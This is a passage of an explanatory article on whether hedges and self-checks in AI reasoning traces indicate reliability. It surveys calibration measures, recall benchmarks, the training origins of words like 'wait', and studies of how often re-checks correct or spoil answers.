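# Hedging and self-checking in AI reasoning traces, and what they show about reliability

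## What a reasoning trace contains and how its reliability is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long working text before it gives its answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. It differs from other language models in having an extra stage of training. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model receives a problem and writes some intermediate text followed by an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make texts that end in correct answers more likely. The procedure typically grades only the answer, not the intermediate text. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the early well-known examples,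 and the leading models of 2026 work this way by default.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working toward an answer. According to OpenAI, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It contains plans, calculations and false starts, along with many remarks that resemble a person thinking aloud, such as "maybe", "wait" and "let me double-check". These remarks appear even when the question is factual, and readers may naturally take them as a guide to how much to trust the answer.

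Often, though, readers can't see the full text of the trace. OpenAI hides the raw text and returns a summary only to developers who ask for one. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, a different model writes the summary, and the company's newer models omit even the summary unless the developer opts in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Of these four companies, only DeepSeek returns the working text alongside the answer, as described in its *Thinking Mode*. "Trace" will refer to both the full text and a provider's summary of it, but the difference matters when counting hedges. OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France describes Paris as a well-known fact and includes a plan to reply briefly, but readers can't tell from it whether the original text contained a "maybe".

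### The parts of a trace

The trace below is invented, but its question comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The question asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which the paper gives as 24 June 1896.

| Invented trace | Label |
|---|---|
| "The question is when Mohammed Racim was born." | Restating the task |
| "I think it was 24 June 1896." | Hedge ("I think") |
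| "Wait, let me double-check the year. Racim, the Algerian artist, born in 1896. That fits." | Re-check |
| "Yes, he was definitely born on 24 June 1896." | Confident restatement |

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "maybe", "I think" or "not sure". A re-check is a passage in which the model returns to an earlier statement to verify it. In a confirmatory re-check, as in this trace, the model keeps the earlier result, while in a corrective one it finds an error and replaces it. A confident restatement repeats an earlier claim in more certain words without new evidence for it. In this trace, "I think" in the second line becomes "definitely" in the fourth, although the model only repeated the same year in between. Every line would read just as well if 1886 replaced 1896 throughout.

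Real traces are longer and messier, but they have the same parts. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) print one in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. It comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, for a question whose answer is the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model names Cleisthenes, adds that he also created the council of 500, considers Pericles, rejects him, and writes near the end that it does not think it is mixing up any details. The researchers cut the trace off at every token and made the model answer immediately. It answered Cleisthenes each time, though its stated confidence rose and fell.

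### Three readings of the same words

Hedges in a trace can be read as reports of uncertainty. On this reading, a model writes "I think" where it is less certain, and a trace full of hedges is a warning. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds on this idea by treating traces as showing how a model expresses and resolves doubt. It computes an uncertainty score from the balance of hedging words and checking words. A fixed word list did not suffice because different models phrase their doubts differently, so the method builds a separate dictionary for each model from that model's own traces. These differences are a small hint that training shapes the vocabulary, regardless of what the words indicate.

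Another possibility is that the text helps the model answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a passage can change the answer whether or not it describes anything. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that turning reasoning on let models correctly answer simple factual questions that were otherwise effectively out of reach, even though these questions contain no steps to reason through. On this reading, a re-check matters because of its effect on the answer, regardless of its tone.

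The third reading is that hedging and checking are a style. Models learn from human writing, people who work through problems on paper write "hmm" and "wait a minute", and training that rewards only the final answer does not specifically discourage the habit. Kambhampati and colleagues argue for this view most forcefully. They discuss an "aha" in the working text of a model DeepSeek had trained, which DeepSeek's paper on R1 presented as a striking behavior. In a person, the word marks a sudden change of mental state. They argue that the model has no such state to change, and that after writing "aha" it differs from its earlier self only in having one more token in its input. This is a good argument against the idea that a mind behind the text had a realization. It is weaker against the report reading as a whole, because some computation selected "aha" over the alternatives, and the choice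 could still carry information about that computation, though measurement is needed to determine whether it does.

The readings predict different things, which is what lets experiments separate them:

- If hedges report uncertainty, they should be more common in traces that end in wrong answers, and they should rise and fall with certainty estimated by other means, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.
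- If a re-check does work, then deleting it or stopping the trace before it should change some answers.
- If the words are only style, they should appear at much the same rate whether the model is right or wrong, and removing them should cost nothing.

More than one reading can be true at once. A model that learned to write "I'm not sure" by imitation may also have learned the sort of question on which people use it, so the phrase could be both style and report. Traces could also do useful work without being reliable reports; *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that they do seem to help performance but have no meaning that an end user could rely on. The answer may differ between hedges and re-checks.

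### Why recall differs from calculation

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and gets 408. It can check the result another way, by calculating 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracting 17, which also gives 408. A mistake in the first calculation would probably not reappear in the second, so the agreement is evidence that the answer is correct.

Racim's date of birth cannot be checked by a second route. This is a recall question, meaning that the answer is a stored fact that cannot be derived and the model has no search or other tools. The model can only recall the date again from the same parameters. If those parameters hold a wrong date, the re-check will tend to return the same wrong date, so agreement shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right. A model can sometimes do a little better by recalling related facts, such as the year of a person's death and the age at death,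 and seeing whether they fit together, but those facts also come from memory.

Thinking can help a model recall facts it has encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these from facts the model has not encoded, and finds that a model often fails to produce an encoded fact when it answers directly. With thinking switched on, models trained for it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to produce directly, but at most about a fifth of the facts they had never encoded. Google's documentation, however, lists fact retrieval, such as answering where DeepMind was founded, among the easy tasks that do not require thinking.

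*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the right reasoning for recalling a fact as "whatever elicits the memory from the model", which need not be deductive or even intelligible to people. That makes a recall trace harder to audit than a calculation. A reader can check a sum line by line to find the bad step, but a recall trace may have no such step even when the answer is wrong. The remaining clues are mostly words like "I think" and "definitely".

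### Calibration and discrimination

To test whether such clues are reliable, researchers need a way to score them. In the simplest case, someone asks a model how sure it is and the model attaches a percentage to each answer, which the literature calls verbalized confidence. Those percentages should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so three quarters of the answers given at 75% should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

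Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a stated confidence of 95% and 40 with a stated confidence of 65%. If 48 of the first group and 12 of the second are correct, its accuracy is 80% on the answers given at 95% confidence and 30% on those given at 65%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

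ECE = 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0.65 − 0.30| = 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.23

A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. This one is overconfident by 23 percentage points on average.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model has 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 28 = 1,344 pairs, the wrong answer does in 12 × 12 = 144, and the remaining 912 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,344 + 912/2) / 2,400 = 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so the model ranks its answers fairly well even though it is badly overconfident.

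The Brier score folds both properties into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Here it comes to 0.2425. Changing only the percentages the model states, and leaving its answers alone, shows how the three measures come apart:

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
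|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 65% (the example) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.2425 |
| 80% and 30% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1800 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2400 |

The model in the last row has learned only its overall hit rate. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is slightly better than the example's, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to doubt. The middle row shows that overconfidence is easier to fix than poor ranking. A reader who knows how often this model is right when it states 95% confidence can treat that figure as 80%, but this kind of relabelling can't fix a signal that ranks answers badly.

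A hedge such as "maybe" doesn't state a probability, so researchers must convert the number of hedges in a trace into one before they can calculate ECE. They can calculate AUROC directly from the count, by ranking answers from fewest hedges to most and measuring how well that ranking places correct answers ahead of incorrect ones.

### SimpleQA and the tests of recall

The scoring also needs questions with undisputed answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The set includes a question only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong.

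SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last grade covers abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Models abstained at very different rates. GPT-4o attempted almost every question and got 38% right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unattempted and got 29% right and 36% wrong.

Which behavior is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −p. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p), which is 90% when p = 9. Under that rule, the model in the worked example would answer the 60 questions it rated at 95%. It would get 48 right and 12 wrong, scoring 48 − 9 × 12 = −60, while abstaining on all 60 would have scored 0.

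Haas and colleagues created SimpleQA Verified by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed duplicates (119 of the original questions asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), corrected or dropped doubtful answers, and tightened the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro led their 2025 comparison, answering 55% of all questions correctly. Models scored nearly perfectly with tools such as search switched on, so the test measures memory only when tools are off. The grading rules also ignore hedges, so the score doesn't measure whether a model's hedges are informative. "I'm not sure" followed by the right answer counts as correct, a tentative wrong answer counts as wrong, and a list of candidates with no choice among them counts as not attempted.

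That requires comparing confidence with accuracy, and Wei and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024. They asked models for a best guess and a percentage stating their confidence in it. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently well below it. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and checked how often its most frequent answer was right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy, so repetition across separate attempts was a better guide to accuracy than the percentage the model stated.

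Newer models are still overconfident. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 938 questions about Korean culture. The model with the most correct answers in the paper's main comparison got 31.6% right and had an ECE of about 0.6. Across the models tested, wrong answers frequently came with a stated confidence near 100%.

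## Why models re-check what they have already stated

Reasoning models learn to re-check their statements largely from mathematics and code, where a second look can expose a mistake. Once they have learned the habit, things other than doubt can trigger it. A model may re-check a date it has just recalled, even though it has only its own memory to check the date against.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek gave the best-known account of the habit's origin in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It rewarded the model only for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for putting its working inside the required tags. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school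 mathematics competition, and its responses grew steadily longer.

DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words in the model's output, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In the example that gave the "aha moment" its name, the model interrupts an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. DeepSeek took this as evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out problem-solving strategies that nobody taught the model.

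Some of the increase in the counts may only reflect length, because longer responses contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from about 33,000 tokens to about 66,000 at step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" spiked.

The base model also had the habit already. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, it wrote "Aha!", "wait" and "Let's check if we made an error". One response, to a problem about Pascal's triangle, contains the stage direction "awkward silence" and then a remark about overthinking. The stage direction does nothing to solve the problem, and the obvious explanation is that the model was imitating human writing. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues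 found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked how often open models used the word "wait" over the course of training. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models almost never used it, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens in 17 of them. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. No other common opener, such as "hmm" or "let me check", replaced it.

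If reinforcement learning rarely creates the word "wait", training data must usually supply it. The clearest case is OLMo-3, whose developers released the model at every stage of training. "Wait" was very rare after pretraining but rose to about four per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. The timing suggests that some base models learned their checking language from the traces of earlier reasoning models, though it can't show which documents were responsible.

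Counting words like "wait" can miss self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without ever picking up the "Wait, wait" style.

### Why reinforcement learning keeps the habit

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what a base model needs to benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

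The researchers then trained Llama on example solutions containing these behaviors before reinforcement learning began, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, but filler text of the same length did not help. During reinforcement learning, checking and backtracking became more frequent, while other habits from the same examples, such as setting subgoals, faded.

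Countdown suits checking unusually well because the question includes the target number, so the model can test any candidate against it. A recall question gives the model no such target. After a while, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another.

Training that rewards only the final answer also does little to discourage needless checks. Suppose re-checking turns a wrong answer into a right one in 2% of traces and a right answer into a wrong one in 1%. Accuracy then rises by one percentage point. In the other 97% of traces, the check changes nothing and doesn't lower the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on length as long as the trace stays under the limit.

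Liu and colleagues identified another push toward length in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method DeepSeek used. GRPO samples several responses to a question and scores each one against the group's average. The version they analyzed then divides each response's score by its number of tokens. If two wrong responses both score −1, the penalty per token is 0.001 in a response of 1,000 tokens but only 0.0001 in one of 10,000. The division therefore weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, while among correct answers it favors short ones. Removing it stopped wrong responses from growing longer and longer during training. Some of the growth that people had interpreted as deepening reflection may thus have come from a flaw in the formula.

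Reinforcement learning does not always make models re-check more often. Kou and colleagues found that it raised OLMo-3's use of "wait" from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, with a peak of 17.0 during training, but their own GRPO setup, starting from the same base model, did not raise it. In another experiment, they taught a small model to open its sentences with "Wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens. Raising the length limit made little difference, so pressure to keep responses short doesn't explain the loss. Reinforcement learning can tolerate the habit because checks take little compute, but whether the habit spreads depends on the details of the training.

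### How smaller models copy it

Many reasoning models skipped this process of discovery because their developers fine-tuned them on another model's traces, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make smaller versions of R1 from existing Qwen and Llama models. According to Kou and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version went from almost never writing "wait" to writing it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Of the 14 models they studied that had learned from traces and started without the word, 13 adopted it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used other words instead, opening sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens and with "perhaps" about 28 times. Its frequent use of "perhaps" does not show that it is far less certain than the other models.

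Models can learn to copy reasoning from a small set of examples, even if many of the answers are wrong. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct. They accepted this because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

DeepSeek also chose the tone deliberately. About 200,000 of its 800,000 examples covered work outside mathematics, code and logic, including writing and factual question answering. For some of these tasks, it prompted its earlier model V3 to write a thinking passage before the answer, and asked for short paragraphs and a "conversational tone that feels natural and engaging". A sample trace about writing a poem begins with "Okay" and soon includes "Hmm". In a model trained on such text, a "hmm" before a recalled fact may come more from a style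 instruction than from difficulty recalling the fact.

### Making a model check by adding "Wait"

A program outside the model can also start a re-check. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, a technique for controlling how long a model reasons. The program can end the trace early by inserting the end marker, or extend it by replacing that marker with "Wait" when the model tries to produce it. The model then continues as though it had written "Wait" itself.

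In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry". It drops one r while spelling the word, arrives at two and tries to finish. The program then adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, spells the word correctly and gets three. Its final response attributes the first answer to a quick reading of the word. The "Wait" doesn't show that the model doubted its count, because the program added it.

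Budget forcing raised the model's AIME score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of 30 problems. The gain leveled off after six rounds, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the benefit inconsistent, with the same model's performance rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth. Even when the technique helps, it shows that a model can write a plausible reconsideration after "Wait" without any earlier sign of doubt.

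### Longer prompts and compressed models

If re-checks depended only on how doubtful a claim was, irrelevant text in the prompt would not affect them. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Shift*, using Qwen3-32B on 500 competition problems. They deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished traces and had the model rewrite them. They kept the problem and the earlier reasoning the same, and varied only how much irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem.

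| Share of rewritten endings containing | No added text | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "Maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| The end of the trace | 21% | 26% | 46% |

The added text also raised the model's stated confidence. Among traces originally written without added text, 62.0% received the top confidence score when the prompt was plain and 90.4% when it included 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Fewer checks therefore went with higher confidence, as expected if doubt triggers checks. But Shakespeare has no bearing on whether an algebra answer is right, so even where checking follows the model's confidence, that confidence can change for reasons unrelated to the answer.

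Some of the lost checks would have been useful. On harder, olympiad-level problems, the researchers ended Gemma 4 31B's traces with an added instruction to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the irrelevant text still in place, and to 71.8% after they removed it.

By contrast, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* that heavy compression made traces longer and more hesitant. Developers often compress a model by quantizing it, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but introduces small rounding errors throughout. When the researchers reduced a small R1-derived model's parameters to 3 bits, its traces grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens per mathematics problem, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%.

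Much of the compressed model's hesitation did harm, although a model that makes more mistakes arguably should hesitate more. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the trace had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 for the original model. In a token-by-token comparison, the two models' predictions differed most at words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", and least at mathematical symbols. The differences were largest where the original model was already unsure which word to write next, so a small rounding error could make the compressed model start doubting again.

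Lotfi and colleagues then made 50 hesitation markers less likely at every step. Traces became 12–23% shorter on average, while accuracy held steady or improved. Penalizing 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, and penalizing the tokens on which the two models agreed most made traces longer and less accurate. The markers therefore caused much of the wasted text, and many of the re-checks they introduced were unnecessary.

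Uncertainty about the next word is different from uncertainty about the answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had models continue several times from the point where a re-check began. In one trace that had already reached the correct result, the model sometimes wrote "Wait" and sometimes restated the result. Confirmatory re-checks tended to open with less probable words than other re-checks. Blocking "wait" whenever its probability was low shortened responses by 8–19% across five models and left accuracy nearly unchanged. Many confirmatory re-checks thus begin at points where the model was nearly as likely to move on as to check, and another run of the same question might not contain them.

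### Evidence that uncertainty triggers checks

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which models trained to state their confidence began checking their work as a side effect. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had small models answer grade-school mathematics problems ten times each. The share of correct answers became the confidence label, so a problem solved in seven of ten attempts got a label of 70. They then fine-tuned the model to state that number after its answer. The model was trained only on this number, with no examples of checking and no reward for it.

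Self-checking appeared in 20% of the Llama model's responses after training, up from under 1.5%. It was concentrated in responses where the model stated low confidence. Responses with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average. With random labels instead of real ones, responses were about 49 tokens shorter on average, which removed most of the extra length. So it seems to matter that the labels are connected to the model's actual success rate, not just that the model writes a number.

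These results call for caution because GPT-4.1 decided which responses counted as self-checking. Kou and colleagues found that one of two such AI judges reported a fall in revisions where human labels showed a rise. Response length shows the same pattern, though, and can be measured without a judge. The model might also have given low confidence scores because it had just produced a long, hesitant text. To test this, Jang and colleagues asked for confidence before the reasoning, and the relation between confidence and accuracy stayed broadly similar. That makes it more likely that both the checks and the score draw on something the model computes about the question, although the test covered mathematics and science questions rather than pure recall.

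Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, offer a theory of what such checks are for. Reasoning errors often go uncorrected because the later steps follow from the mistake without contradicting it. The model may carry an internal signal that something is wrong, but they argue that this signal can't affect later text until the model puts it into words. Writing "Wait, is that correct?" makes the doubt part of the input for everything that follows.

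The argument is too strong as stated. A typical language model also draws on internal states from earlier positions when it produces a token, so an unwritten doubt can still have an effect. The weaker claim, that writing a doubt down makes correction more likely, has experimental support. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway and inserted a short expression of doubt that did not point to the error. Around 15% then recovered. When they cut a solution off at 90% of its length and added nothing, almost none recovered. But the experiment can't show how many correct solutions the same phrase would have made wrong, because they started only from wrong ones.

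Removing expressions of doubt hurt performance. Banning nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", lowered it by around 10%. The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter R1-derived model on 800 of its own correct solutions that expressed no doubt, and its AIME score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Lotfi and colleagues penalized similar words without such a drop, probably because a penalty still lets the model write "wait" when that word is very likely, while a ban removes useful checks along with unnecessary ones.

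Across four reasoning models, only about 24% of the doubts that arose without a visible error were about reasoning that was actually wrong. Kim and colleagues call expressing uncertainty a "linguistic habit" because 800 examples are enough to instill or suppress it, but they think the habit is useful.

### A learned habit with an imperfect trigger

A word learned by imitation can still indicate something about the speaker's state. People learn to say "um" by hearing others say it, but they say it more when they are stuck. Kou and colleagues tested whether models similarly write "wait" more often after an error. They gave models correct partial solutions to mathematics problems, along with versions containing a single arithmetic error, and looked for the word in the next two sentences. OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of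 those without. Its base model did so after 47.1% and 19.9%, respectively.

"Wait" is therefore both inherited and informative, but less informative than those percentages suggest. If 5% of the steps in a trace were wrong, then out of 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 37 of the 50 wrong ones and 241 of the 950 correct ones, so only 13% of the waits would come after an error. If 20% of the steps were wrong, the share would be 42%. A reader would also need the rates for the particular model, because training changed them considerably even within one family.

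*Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning when it comes before a jump in the answer's probability, and to introduce verification or restatement when it comes after, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

Arithmetic errors are also an easy test of self-checking, because the model can redo the sum. To write "wait" more often after a wrong birth date than after a right one, the model would need some internal sign that its memory of the date is weak. The arithmetic experiment can't show whether the model has such a sign.

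## How often a re-check finds an error

In mathematics, roughly nine in ten re-checks confirm the earlier result, according to studies that count them. That share alone can't show whether checking works, because a model that makes few errors has few to correct. Judging whether it works also requires knowing what share of errors the checks caught and what share of correct results they turned into errors. Few studies report those rates, but several publish enough numbers to estimate them.

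### How researchers count re-checks

To count re-checks, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) split traces into steps at every line break and used GPT-5 to classify each step. GPT-5 labelled a step as reflective only if the step explicitly commented on the reasoning, as in "I should check". It then read each reflective step in context, separated re-checks from "rethinks", in which the reasoning model changes its approach, and sorted the re-checks into confirmatory and corrective ones. A human expert independently labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert found 428 confirmatory re-checks and 54 corrective ones, so 89% were confirmatory.

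In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark every line of a trace that gave an answer to the problem, and treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Human raters accepted about 94% of the answers the model marked. A separate program tested whether each answer was right. If the right answer is 15 and a trace gives 12, then 15, then 15 again, the first reflection is corrective and the second is confirmatory. This method misses re-checks of intermediate results, but it records whether the answer was right before and after each reflection.

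Re-checks are harder to label when no explicit phrase marks them. Liu and colleagues, who shortened traces by blocking improbable uses of "wait", used an open model to identify confirmatory re-checks, and its labels matched their hand labels only 80.6% of the time. They attribute the mismatches mainly to passages that repeat an earlier conclusion without a phrase such as "that's correct".

### Most checks in mathematics confirm the result

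Long and colleagues studied traces from four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, working on problems from two years of the AIME, the easier AMC competition and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that current models mostly solve. Reflective steps often made up about a third of a trace or more. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40–58% of the reflective steps were re-checks. Across the benchmarks, about 85–95% of re-checks confirmed the earlier result.

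That share depends on which re-checks researchers collect. For a later experiment, Long and colleagues gathered about 10,000 re-checks from older competition problems, and GPT-5 judged only around 70% of them unnecessary, meaning that they confirmed the earlier work.

Kang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a wider range of models. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

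Both studies also found that models often check more on easier problems, so a long run of re-checks is a poor sign that a question was hard. All four models that Long and colleagues tested had their highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH500. In the other study, Magistral-Small gave an average of 9.3 successive answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.9 on the harder 2024 AIME, although two of the eight models did not give more answers on MATH500.

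### What the confirmatory share leaves out

Checks can be useful even if they mostly confirm results. Suppose two models each produce 100 results, check every result once and never change a correct result to an incorrect one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before checking | 5 | 20 |
| Errors the checks correct | 4 | 1 |
| Confirmatory checks | 96% | 99% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 5% |
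| Confirmed results that are right | 99% | 81% |

Model A and Model B confirm their original results in almost the same share of checks, but Model A's checks remove most of its errors and Model B's remove hardly any. A confirmation from Model A is therefore good evidence that the result is right. Before checking, 80% of Model B's results were already right, and a confirmation barely raises that probability.

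Two rates separate these cases. The catch rate is the share of checked errors that the re-check catches, and the spoil rate is the share of checked correct results that it spoils. Researchers use various names for these rates. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images as well as text, calls the share of errors that a model identifies "error recall".

The labels in *Self-Verification Dilemma* can't provide either rate, because the researchers told GPT-5 to use the same label for checks that confirmed a right result, reaffirmed a wrong one, or introduced a new error. The 85–95% figure therefore includes both harmless repetition and missed errors, and the researchers' description of these checks as redundant fits only the repetition. Kang and colleagues recorded confirmations of right and wrong results separately, but their headline figure of 90% combines them.

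Their accuracy figures are more useful. Comparing the first answer in each trace with the final one shows how many errors the later text removed, after subtracting any it added:

| Model | MATH500 accuracy, first → final | Net errors removed | AIME 2024 accuracy, first → final | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% |
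| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 76.4% → 78.5% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 53.3% → 52.1% | None (errors rose 3%) |

Reflection removed between a third and two thirds of these models' errors on the easier problems, where much of the checking looks wasteful, but almost none on the harder ones. Averaged over all five sets of problems, it raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points while using 17–48% of the tokens.

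Some of the apparent corrections may not be real. If the language model that marked the answers treated an intermediate value as an answer, ordinary progress would look like a correction. A marking error rate of about 6% is large compared with a gain of 3 to 5 points. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

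### When checking pays

Whether a check raises accuracy depends on how often the model was right beforehand. If *a* is the accuracy before the check, *c* the catch rate and *s* the spoil rate, and every caught error gets the right replacement, then:

accuracy after the check = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If 90% of results are correct, and a re-check fixes 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the correct ones, accuracy falls to 88.5% (0.855 + 0.030). The check does harm because there are nine times as many correct results to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Repeating it can make this worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked their answers over several rounds flagged more of the wrong ones but also left fewer of the right ones alone, and they spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

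The condition is much easier to meet if the model can reject a result and try again, because rejecting a right step then leads to another attempt instead of an error. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified model that judges each step as soon as it has written it and, after a rejection, writes a new step from the same starting point. They proved that with unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy whenever the model rejects a larger share of its wrong steps than of its right ones. With the same numbers as before, the model accepts 95% of its right steps and 70% of its wrong ones, so 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.070), or 92.4%, of the accepted steps are right.

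This result helps explain why reasoning models can benefit from mediocre checks, as Yu and colleagues found in tiny models trained on multiplication and Sudoku. It applies poorly to recall. The proof assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first, but a model that has stored a fact wrongly will tend to repeat the error.

### What happens without the checks

Removing re-checks from a trace tests their value more directly than labelling them. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was starting a re-check, and their program then inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. The wording mattered, because after a bare "No need to check" the model sometimes started the same check again and again.

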